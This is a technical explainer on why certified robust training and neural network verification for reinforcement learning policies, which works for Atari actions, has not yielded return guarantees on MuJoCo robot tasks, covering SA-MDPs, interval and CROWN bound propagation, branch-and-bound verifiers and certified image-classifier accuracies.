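# Certified robust training for deep reinforcement learning and why it has not scaled to MuJoCo tasks

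## Perturbed observations, certificates and the MuJoCo tasks

Certified robust training trains neural networks so that a computer can later prove something about how they behave when someone tampers slightly with their inputs. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, such as a simulated robot, and the tampering changes what the agent observes. For example, a joint sensor may read slightly too high, or some pixels of a video frame may be slightly too bright. The proofs work fairly well for single decisions in Atari video games. MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose hopping, running and walking robots are the usual benchmark for continuous control. The same kind of training runs without trouble on these robots and often makes agents more robust, but nobody has obtained a useful guarantee on the reward of a full episode at the perturbation sizes used in training.

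### Decisions, returns and policies

Researchers model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (S, A, R, p, γ), where S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions the agent can take. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The discounted return multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is commonly 0.99.

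A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy network computes π. For a simulated robot, the network takes in numbers describing posture and speed and outputs motor torques.

Two training algorithms, DQN and PPO, appear often in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) handles a finite set of actions. Its network estimates the return Q(s, a) that would follow from taking each action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly, so it also works for continuous actions such as torques. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much one update can change the policy. On MuJoCo tasks, a PPO network usually outputs the mean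 of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its torques.

### An adversary that touches only the observations

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the field's standard model for perturbed observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to the MDP tuple a perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν with ν(s) ∈ B(s) for every s. The agent sees only ν(s) and draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment moves from the true state s according to p(s′ | s, a).

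The SA-MDP paper gives the example of a car that steers by GPS. A false reading doesn't change the car's true position, but it makes the driver turn at the wrong place and hit a wall. In an SA-MDP, the adversary likewise does harm only through the agent's actions. In a robust Markov decision process, an older model, the agent sees the true state and the adversary alters the transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or limb length. Partially observable models also include faulty observations, but the faults come from a fixed distribution, whereas the SA-MDP adversary picks the worst one available.

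In nearly all experiments, B(s) is a box. The adversary may shift each coordinate of the observation by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε}. It may shift all coordinates at once, each up or down, and the budget resets at every step.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies a recursive equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

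The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, and the true s appears everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the correct values, which makes the exact worst case computable in a small environment with known transitions. This computation isn't possible for a MuJoCo robot because its state is continuous and the learning algorithm has access to the simulator only through samples.

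Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state environment in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns nothing once an adversary makes the states look like one another. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still collects some reward. They also proved that the best policy may have to randomise, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state, neither of which happens in an ordinary Markov decision process.

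The harm from perturbing observations within a small box depends heavily on how the perturbation is chosen. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and it averaged a return of about 4,620. Random perturbations with ε = 0.05 lowered that to 4,480, and two deliberate attacks lowered it to 4,589 and 4,469. Another attack, which first learns its own estimate of how good each action is, lowered it to 914. The first three results alone would have made the agent look robust. An attack can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it finds, which is the reason to want a proof that bounds the worst case.

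### Three things one might prove

An unchanged-action certificate, the simplest kind, proves that at a given state the agent picks the same action for every observation in B(s). For DQN, this means that the same action has the highest Q(ŝ, a) for all ŝ ∈ B(s). The certificate requires a finite set of actions, so it doesn't suit torques, which are real numbers that change slightly with almost any change to the input.

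For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a bounded-action certificate, a number U such that ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every ŝ ∈ B(s). Such a number always exists, but it can be too large to be useful. If each torque lies between −1 and 1, a proof that confines it to an interval of width 2 establishes nothing, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

Both of these are per-step certificates because they concern the policy's output at one observation. A return certificate covers the whole episode and guarantees that the expected return stays above a stated value under every allowed adversary. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) writes the requirement as R(π) − R(π∘ν) < Δ for all allowed ν, where π∘ν is the policy acting on the adversary's observations and Δ is the largest tolerable loss.

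When actions are discrete, certificates for individual steps can sometimes guarantee the outcome of a whole episode. If the environment is deterministic and the action is provably unchanged at every step of a run, the attacked run is identical to the clean one and has the same return. Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning for the Atari game Pong, where they could certify every action in their test episodes. The guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested.

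A bound on the action at each step does not by itself bound the loss in return, as a toy system from Yang and colleagues shows. The state s is a single number, starting at 1. The policy's action a equals the number it observes, the reward at each step is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus zero-mean noise. The adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5, so the action is provably within 0.5 of the one the policy would choose from the true state. Without an adversary, the expected return over two steps is 6. Propagating intervals through both steps gives a range from 4 to 8, and an adversary that always subtracts 0.5 attains the certified lower bound of 4. The loss is therefore 0.5 after one step and 2 after two. Extending the same arithmetic to a third step gives a loss of 5.5, out of a clean return of 14. The bound on the action stays at 0.5 throughout, but the loss grows because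 each wrong action also shifts the state from which the next step starts.

This toy system is unstable by construction (its state doubles every step), and a well-trained walking robot may correct some of its errors. Still, a policy can be locally robust at every step and become unsafe through compounding errors, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They organise the field partly by the difference between step-wise and multi-step guarantees.

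MuJoCo rewards make the problem harder. In the Hopper task, the one-legged robot's episode ends as soon as its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians or sinks too low, and the agent loses all later rewards. The Humanoid task gives 5 points for each step the robot stays upright, which adds up to 5,000 over a full episode even if it never walks. A proof about the return therefore has to rule out a fall, or at least show that none can happen before a certain step.

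### Training on attacks and training on bounds

Adversarial training and certified training both try to make the policy's loss small at the worst observation in B(s). Neither can compute that worst case exactly for a network of realistic size, and they miss it from opposite sides:

loss at the observation an attack finds ≤ worst loss in B(s) ≤ loss computed from provable bounds

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the perturbations that an attack finds. A low value does not guarantee robustness, because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It computes this bound by bound propagation, which passes guaranteed limits on the input through each layer of the network to obtain guaranteed limits on the output. A low bound guarantees that the true worst-case loss is also low, but the bound may be far above the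 true value, in which case training tries to reduce losses that no allowed perturbation can cause.

The simplest form of adversarial training performed poorly in reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on Hopper during half of its training steps, its return without any attack fell from about 3,168 to 174, and attacking at every step reduced it to 6. A plausible explanation is that a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so one that keeps falling over in training sees little else, whereas an image classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs. The experiment does not isolate the cause, however.

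In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced RADIAL, a method that trains on provable bounds. They decline to call such methods certified defences because the training supplies no certificate for unseen data. A certificate has to be computed afterwards for each observation, and the attempt may fail. For the MuJoCo tasks, they report the rewards they measured while their agents were under attack. Much of the MuJoCo literature likewise uses provable bounds in training but evaluates the agents by experiment.

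### The tasks and their budgets

Most researchers now run these tasks through Gymnasium, a software library from the Farama Foundation. The sizes and episode lengths below come from the foundation's *Cart Pole*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is much simpler than the others and does not use MuJoCo.

| Task | Numbers in one observation | Actions | Longest episode | Usual training ε |
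|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2, discrete | 500 steps | no common value |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 torques | 1,000 steps | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 torques | 1,000 steps | 0.05 (Zhang and colleagues), 0.075 (Oikarinen and colleagues) |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 torques | 1,000 steps | 0.15 (Oikarinen and colleagues), 0.075 (Yang and colleagues) |
| Ant | 111 (older), 105 (current) | 8 torques | 1,000 steps | 0.2 (Zhang and colleagues), 0.05 (Yang and colleagues) |
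| Humanoid | 376 (older), 348 (current) | 17 torques | 1,000 steps | 0.075 |
| Atari | 7,056 (84×84 pixels) | discrete, number depends on the game | depends on the game | 1/255 |

The budgets in the last column are in different units. For MuJoCo, ε applies to normalised coordinates. In one set of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, measured while an ordinary agent ran undisturbed, so a budget of 0.075 lets the adversary move a joint angle by 7.5% of that angle's typical spread. For Atari, ε applies to pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1/255 is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Although 0.075 is about 19 times 1/255, that ratio is a poor guide to which adversary is stronger. Comparing budgets is more meaningful within MuJoCo. Yang and colleagues, whose CAROL system certifies returns through a learned model of the environment,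 trained with budgets of 0.05 and 0.075 but computed their certificates at 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller.

The observation dimensions of the two largest robots also depend on the software version. The older Gym documentation lists 111 numbers for Ant, made up of 27 positions and velocities and 84 contact forces. With some versions of the software that connects Python to the simulator, all 84 forces were always zero. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page for version 4 lists 27 numbers by default, and version 5 restored 78 of the forces, leaving out six that never carried information. Agents in two papers that report results on "Ant" may therefore have received quite different inputs.

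Of the 348 numbers in the current Humanoid observation, 45 are positions and velocities. The other 303 are masses, inertias, body velocities and forces, and many of them follow from the robot's posture and motion. The box B(s) does not account for these dependencies, so the adversary may show the agent readings that no physical humanoid could produce, and a certificate has to cover those readings too.

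### Is a MuJoCo observation high-dimensional?

Researchers disagree about whether MuJoCo observations have many dimensions, though the number of dimensions is often given as the reason guarantees are missing for these tasks. Oikarinen and colleagues describe MuJoCo as having "relatively low-dimensional inputs", while Yang and colleagues call Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant "high-dimensional". Both papers include Hopper and Walker2d, whose observations have 11 and 17 dimensions.

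One group is comparing 17 numbers with an Atari frame, which has far more, and the other with the systems that control engineers verify by exploring the state space piece by piece, which have far fewer. Marzari and colleagues describe how verifiers tighten a loose bound by cutting the input region into smaller regions, each handled separately. Cutting every coordinate once gives 16 regions for CartPole, 2,048 for Hopper, 131,072 for Walker2d and more than 10³³ for the 111-dimensional Ant. A method that relies on such cutting becomes impractical somewhere around Walker2d, although good verifiers cut only where it helps.

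The Atari certificates, however, come from bound propagation, which handles the whole box in one pass without cutting it. If the size of the observation were what stops bound propagation, Pong, which has more inputs, should be harder to certify than Hopper, but Hopper is the task without the guarantee. Hopper also has the smaller network. Zhang and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units for their MuJoCo PPO agents, compared with three convolutional layers and a 512-unit layer for Atari.

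The paradox arises partly because the Atari and MuJoCo comparison involves different kinds of certificate and different perturbation budgets. The Atari successes mostly certify that the agent's action won't change under perturbations of up to one brightness level. The certificate missing on MuJoCo would bound the return of a policy with continuous actions, under perturbations of up to several hundredths of a standard deviation. Higher dimension may well make certification harder within MuJoCo, and Yang and colleagues blame it for their difficulties with Ant. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a robot with 11-number observations causes trouble that a game with 7,056 pixels does not.

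## How bounds pass through a policy network and why they loosen

Unchanged-action and bounded-action certificates start from the same calculation, which finds guaranteed limits on the policy network's outputs over the whole box B(s).

A policy network alternates linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. An activation function then transforms each resulting number z, called the pre-activation, separately. The usual choices are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Bound propagation needs one rule for linear layers and one for activations.

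### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre c and radius r, and pass it through a linear layer as follows:

new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. Their signs don't affect the radius because the adversary can push each input towards whichever end moves the output further. ReLU and tanh never decrease, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)] under ReLU and [tanh l, tanh u] under tanh. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

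A policy small enough to work through by hand has two observation coordinates, two hidden ReLU units and one torque a:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Suppose the true observation is (0.1, 0) and ε = 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Without an adversary, both hidden units output 0.1 and the torque is 0.

Under IBP, both pre-activations have centre 0.1 and radius 0.2, so each lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. ReLU turns this interval into [0, 0.3]. Subtracting one interval from the other gives a torque in [−0.3, 0.3].

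The torque's true range is [−0.2, 0.2]. A torque of 0.3 would require the first unit to output 0.3 and the second to output 0. The first unit reaches 0.3 only at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where the second unit outputs 0.1. IBP combines the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other, although no single observation produces both.

### Lost correlation

An extreme case shows the same error more clearly. Let x lie between −ε and ε, let two hidden units both equal x, and let the output be their difference, which is always 0. IBP stores [−ε, ε] for each unit but cannot record that they are equal, so it returns [−2ε, 2ε].

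*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives the general formula for networks without activations. With two weight matrices, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so contributions of opposite sign can't cancel. The two radii are equal only if, for every input and output, all paths through the hidden units push the output in the same direction. In the small policy, x₂ meets this condition because increasing it raises the torque through both units, but increasing x₁ raises the torque through one unit and lowers it through the other.

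Mao and colleagues measure how loose IBP is by dividing the true radius by the IBP radius, a ratio they call tightness, which equals 1 when IBP is exact. For two layers of random Gaussian weights, the ratio of the average radii falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hidden units. With 64 hidden units, the width used for MuJoCo policies, their formula gives about 0.16, so the IBP interval is about six times too wide. ReLUs make the interval tighter by a factor of about √2. Adding layers loosens the bounds more than adding hidden units does, because tightness shrinks exponentially with depth.

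These tightness figures depend heavily on how the network was trained. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training with ε = 2/255, and 0.80 after training on IBP bounds with the same ε. A wide IBP interval on a network trained without bounds is therefore very weak evidence that the network is fragile. MuJoCo policies are much smaller than image classifiers, so their bounds should loosen less, but these measurements don't cover them.

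### Linear relaxation and CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN tracks how neurons depend on the input by enclosing each activation between two straight lines and combining the lines algebraically.

For a ReLU whose pre-activation lies between l and u, there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and equals z. If u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Neither case involves any error. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, which means that the adversary may be able to switch it on or off. CROWN then uses

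αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line, with slope u/(u − l), joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The calculation then runs backwards from the output, which is called backward substitution. To find an upper limit, CROWN writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes the pre-activations in terms of the layer before, collects terms, and repeats until only observation coordinates remain. The resulting linear expression is easy to maximise over a box, because each coordinate takes its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest if it is negative.

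In the small policy, l = −0.1 and u = 0.3 for both units. The upper line is 0.75z + 0.075 and the lower line is z. This gives

a ≤ 0.75z₁ + 0.075 − z₂

= 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.075 − (x₁ − x₂)

= −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.075

The maximum is 0.25, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1. By symmetry, the lower limit is −0.25. Most of the improvement over IBP comes from collecting terms, because the two contributions of x₁, 0.75 and −1, nearly cancel.

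They don't cancel fully because CROWN relaxes each unstable ReLU separately. In the example with two identical hidden units, if both equal x, backward substitution finds that their difference is exactly 0. If both equal ReLU(x), the true difference is still 0, but CROWN uses an upper line for one and a lower line for the other and returns [−ε, ε], the same interval as IBP.

The choice of lower slope matters too. In the small policy, α = 0 gives a torque limit of 0.3, no better than IBP, while α = 0.75 gives 0.225. Setting α = 0.75 makes the two lines parallel, as an older method called Fast-Lin always does. But on large image classifiers, CROWN's rule certified perturbations 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. No fixed rule is best everywhere, so later versions, called α-CROWN, search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

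Tanh is curved, so its linear relaxation has some error at every neuron whose interval has nonzero width. When the interval lies entirely above zero, CROWN uses a tangent as the upper line and the chord between the curve's endpoints as the lower line, and it swaps them when the interval lies below zero. When the interval contains zero, it uses two tangents, one through each endpoint. Zhang, Weng and colleagues certified perturbations averaging 0.026 per pixel for a three-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits, and 0.012 for a tanh network of the same size and similar accuracy. The networks were trained separately, so part of that gap may be a real difference in robustness. The result is still relevant to MuJoCo, where PPO policies often use tanh.

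CROWN takes more computation than IBP because it needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines, and it finds them by treating each neuron in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons with n outputs, the time grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for running the network once. For a Hopper policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, one run takes about 5,000 multiplications, and the formula for CROWN gives around 2.4 million, ignoring constant factors. A computer can do either in a fraction of a second, but the difference matters during training, which repeats the calculation for every observation in every batch. CROWN-IBP reduces the computation by using intervals for the hidden neurons and backward substitution only for the output.

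Early versions of linear relaxation needed a new derivation for each type of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this derivation in auto_LiRPA, a software library presented in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). The library represents a function as a graph of elementary operations and applies a relaxation to each one, much as standard software computes gradients. The bounds are differentiable, so a training algorithm can minimise them. The function can include more than the policy. Adding a model of the robot's motion, for instance, makes it possible to bound several time steps at once.

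### What the number of dimensions does

Every coordinate that the adversary can shift adds to the radius in the first layer. If the weights leading to one hidden unit are w₁, …, w_d, the radius of its pre-activation is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so how much the radius grows with d depends on the size of the weights.

For a rough estimate, assume that the weight vector has length 1 and points in a random direction. Each weight is then approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, a fact that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) use in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* for a similar calculation. Adding up d such values gives

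first-layer radius ≈ ε√(2d/π)

The table applies this formula to the usual training budgets. A first-layer ReLU is unstable when its pre-activation is closer to 0 than the radius. The last column estimates the share of first-layer ReLUs that are unstable, assuming that the coordinates are normalised to unit variance and that pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution.

| Input | d | ε | First-layer radius | Unstable ReLUs |
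|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 13% |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 16% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 38% |
| Ant (older version) | 111 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Ant (older version) | 111 | 0.2 | 1.68 | 91% |
| Humanoid (older version) | 376 | 0.075 | 1.16 | 75% |
| Atari frame, every pixel connected | 7,056 | 1/255 | 0.26 | not comparable |
| Atari frame, 8×8 filter | 64 | 1/255 | 0.025 | not comparable |

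The radius depends on both the input dimension and the budget. An Atari frame has about 640 times as many inputs as Hopper, but its radius is only 1.3 times as large because its budget is 19 times smaller. With Hopper's budget, the Atari radius would be about 5. At the same budget, Humanoid's radius is almost six times Hopper's. The two Ant rows differ only in budget, and their radii differ by a factor of four.

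The comparison with Atari is only approximate. The two budgets are measured on different scales, so the table leaves out Atari's share of unstable units. The first layer of an Atari network is also convolutional, so each unit takes input from only a small patch of pixels, and Shi and colleagues count only the inputs in that patch. For an 8×8 filter on a single frame, the radius drops to 0.025, about an eighth of Hopper's. On this estimate, the first layer of an Atari network faces a weaker adversary than that of a Hopper policy.

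Trained weights aren't random, either, and training could move a policy a long way within the range of possible radii. A unit that depends on a single coordinate has a radius of ε for any d, and a unit that weights all coordinates equally has a radius of ε√d. For Humanoid at ε = 0.075, these extremes are 0.075 and 1.45.

The first-layer radius is exact, because for any single unit some allowed observation reaches each end of the interval. More dimensions give this adversary more power, and a better verifier can't reduce that power. The bounds loosen after the first layer, when wider pre-activation intervals make more ReLUs unstable and the output combines values that no single observation could produce together.

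Later layers widen the intervals further. Shi and colleagues calculate that, under a common weight initialization, a layer with n inputs multiplies the average width of the IBP intervals by √n/4. This factor is 2 for 64 inputs and 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, which has 32,768. MuJoCo policies are narrower and shallower than image classifiers, so growth inside the network is less of a problem for them.

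### Exact verification

An exact verifier answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether any observation in the box makes the torque exceed 0.21. For a ReLU network, one could in principle try every combination of on and off units. Once the combination is fixed, the network is linear, and the question can be answered quickly by linear programming. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to show that a correct guess of the combination is easy to check. But k unstable units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, which makes it hard to try them all.

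Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that even approximate answers are hard to compute when the number of layers is unlimited.

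For exact methods, input dimension is an obstacle in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the running time of brute-force enumeration scales with the number of inputs essentially as well as any exact method's can. A single layer of 64 ReLUs can divide a four-dimensional input space into at most about 680,000 regions, each with its own combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For Hopper's 11 dimensions, the limit is about 930 billion. Most of those regions lie outside any small box around one observation, so practical problems are usually much easier than the worst case. Bound propagation does not enumerate regions.

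Practical verifiers combine the two approaches in branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts only when the bound for the whole box is too loose to give an answer. The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it usually proceeds on control problems. It first runs an attack, because a single counterexample ends the search. If the attack fails, it tries one pass of bound propagation, and it branches only if the resulting bound is too loose. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

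Branching tightens the bound for the small policy. CROWN's limit of 0.25 is too high to prove that the torque stays below 0.21. α,β-CROWN can choose which coordinate to split by multiplying the size of each coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that coordinate's interval. This gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for x₁ and 1.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 for x₂, so it splits x₂ at 0. When x₂ is positive, z₁ can't be negative, so the first ReLU is stable and the bound simplifies to 2x₂, which is at most 0.2. When x₂ is negative, the limit is 0.067. The larger limit, 0.2, proves the claim and equals the true maximum. Splitting x₁ in half instead would have given 0.233, which is too high to prove the claim.

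A verifier can also branch on a neuron, treating z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 as separate cases, so that the second ReLU is linear in each. But ordinary bound propagation searches the whole box, including points that violate the case's condition. In the case z₂ ≥ 0, it still returns a bound of 0.25, which comes from the point x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, even though z₂ is −0.1 there.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) fixes this by adding βz₂ to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. The bound stays valid because z₂ is not negative in this case. Choosing β = 0.25 cancels the x₁ term and lowers the limit to 0.225. Linear programming could also handle the condition, but it is slower and doesn't run on graphics processors. Beta-CROWN is complete, meaning that it will settle the question given enough time to split every unstable ReLU.

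The estimates in the table suggest that about 10 of the 64 ReLUs in a first layer would be unstable for Hopper and 48 for Humanoid. That allows up to about 1,000 on/off combinations for Hopper and 3 × 10¹⁴ for Humanoid, before counting the second layer. A good verifier rules out most combinations early, but it has far more to rule out for Humanoid. Splitting a tanh unit only narrows the interval, which reduces the error but doesn't make the unit linear.

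Since at least 2022, the strongest tools in the annual neural network verification competition have used this combination of linear bound propagation and branching on graphics processors, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). α,β-CROWN came first of seven ranked tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so they could not do well by guessing.

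Verification methods can handle much larger networks than the first exact solvers could. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver and tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. According to Zhang, Weng and colleagues, Reluplex could need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify a perturbation size for a network of more than 10,000 neurons, but its result is a safe underestimate, whereas Reluplex finds the exact value.

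### How verifiers perform on policies

Most of these results concern image classifiers. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on reinforcement learning policies for four tasks: ACAS Xu, Dubins rejoin (an aircraft flying back into formation), CartPole and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). For each query, the verifiers checked whether sensor noise could make the policy choose an unsafe action at a single step.

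On ACAS Xu, many tools performed similarly. On the other policies, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. According to the survey, the tools α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled especially well because of their tight linear relaxations and efficient branching.

Mapping the whole region of inputs where a policy acts unsafely is harder. On VCAS, another collision-avoidance problem, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which uses linear relaxation, covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. It covered about three quarters of the region in 32 seconds for CartPole and 85 seconds for LunarLander, and 79% in 656 seconds for Dubins rejoin. Two methods that accept a small chance of error were faster on all four tasks.

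All the policies in the single-step comparison were fully connected ReLU networks that chose from a finite set of actions. None controlled a MuJoCo robot, and their observations were small, with 8 numbers for LunarLander. The comparison therefore gives no direct evidence about policies that output torques, use tanh units or take observations as large as Humanoid's.

Checking a torque limit is nevertheless the same kind of query, since it tests whether an output can cross a threshold. A Hopper policy with 128 hidden units is also smaller than the ACAS Xu networks that verifiers now handle routinely. A verifier could probably compute the range of a single Hopper action almost exactly, at least for a ReLU policy. But an exact verifier can only remove the looseness of the bound. In the small policy, it narrows the torque interval from ±0.3 to ±0.2. The adversary can actually produce the remaining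 ±0.2, and only a different policy or a smaller budget could reduce it.

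## How far certified training has scaled in image classification

Researchers developed certified training on image classifiers, and reinforcement learning methods took their losses and schedules from that work. Image benchmarks show most clearly how much certified training lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### From bounds to a training loss

An image classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Let mᵢ be the margin by which the correct class's logit exceeds that of wrong class i. The standard cross-entropy loss, summed over the wrong classes, is

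loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

Certified training replaces each margin with Lᵢ, a proven lower limit on that margin over the whole box of allowed perturbations:

robust loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ))

The loss rises as any margin shrinks, so the robust loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss. If every Lᵢ is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a logit of 3 and the only other class a logit of 1. The margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If bound propagation confines the correct logit to [2, 4] and the wrong one to [0, 2.5], the margin could be as low as −0.5, and the robust loss is 0.97. Training can reduce the robust loss by moving the logits apart or by narrowing the intervals. Narrowing the intervals requires smaller weights, or weights that push the output in the same direction along every path, and both restrict what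 the network can compute.

Subtracting one logit's interval from another's ignores the correlation between the two logits. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) avoids this by treating the subtraction as part of the last linear layer and bounding each margin directly.

### Raising ε gradually and mixing losses

An untrained network can have very wide IBP intervals, so the robust loss at full ε may teach it little except to shrink its outputs. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε slowly from 0 to its target, over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). They also mixed in the ordinary loss on unperturbed, or clean, images:

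κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × robust loss

Earlier schedules lowered κ from 1 to 0 while raising ε. Current schedules are shorter. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, De Palma trains for 160 epochs with a target ε of 2/255. The first epoch uses only the clean loss, the next 80 raise ε to the target, and the rest keep it there.

Many later researchers dropped κ, which seems to have been a mistake. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned it together with all the other training settings and found that it strongly affected the results of IBP training.

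The strongest recent methods also train on attacks. MTL-IBP minimises α × robust loss + (1 − α) × loss under attack. De Palma sets α to 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 at ε = 8/255. SABR runs IBP on only a small box around a perturbation that an attack has found. These losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier has to certify each test image after training, and De Palma allows it up to 600 seconds per image.

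Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design trained only on attacks. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities.

### Current accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. The table lists the best results up to mid-2026. The figures for ordinary training come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which retrained the main methods under the same conditions. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and downscaled ImageNet has 1,000.

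| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.21% | 65.08% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, ReLU networks | 91.27% | 53.69% | 35.84% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 47.96% | 39.75% | 30.67% | MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) |
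| Downscaled ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | no comparable figure | 28.17% | 13.96% | CC-Dist (De Palma) |

On downscaled ImageNet, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher reached a clean accuracy of 40.30%, 12 points more than the certified network.

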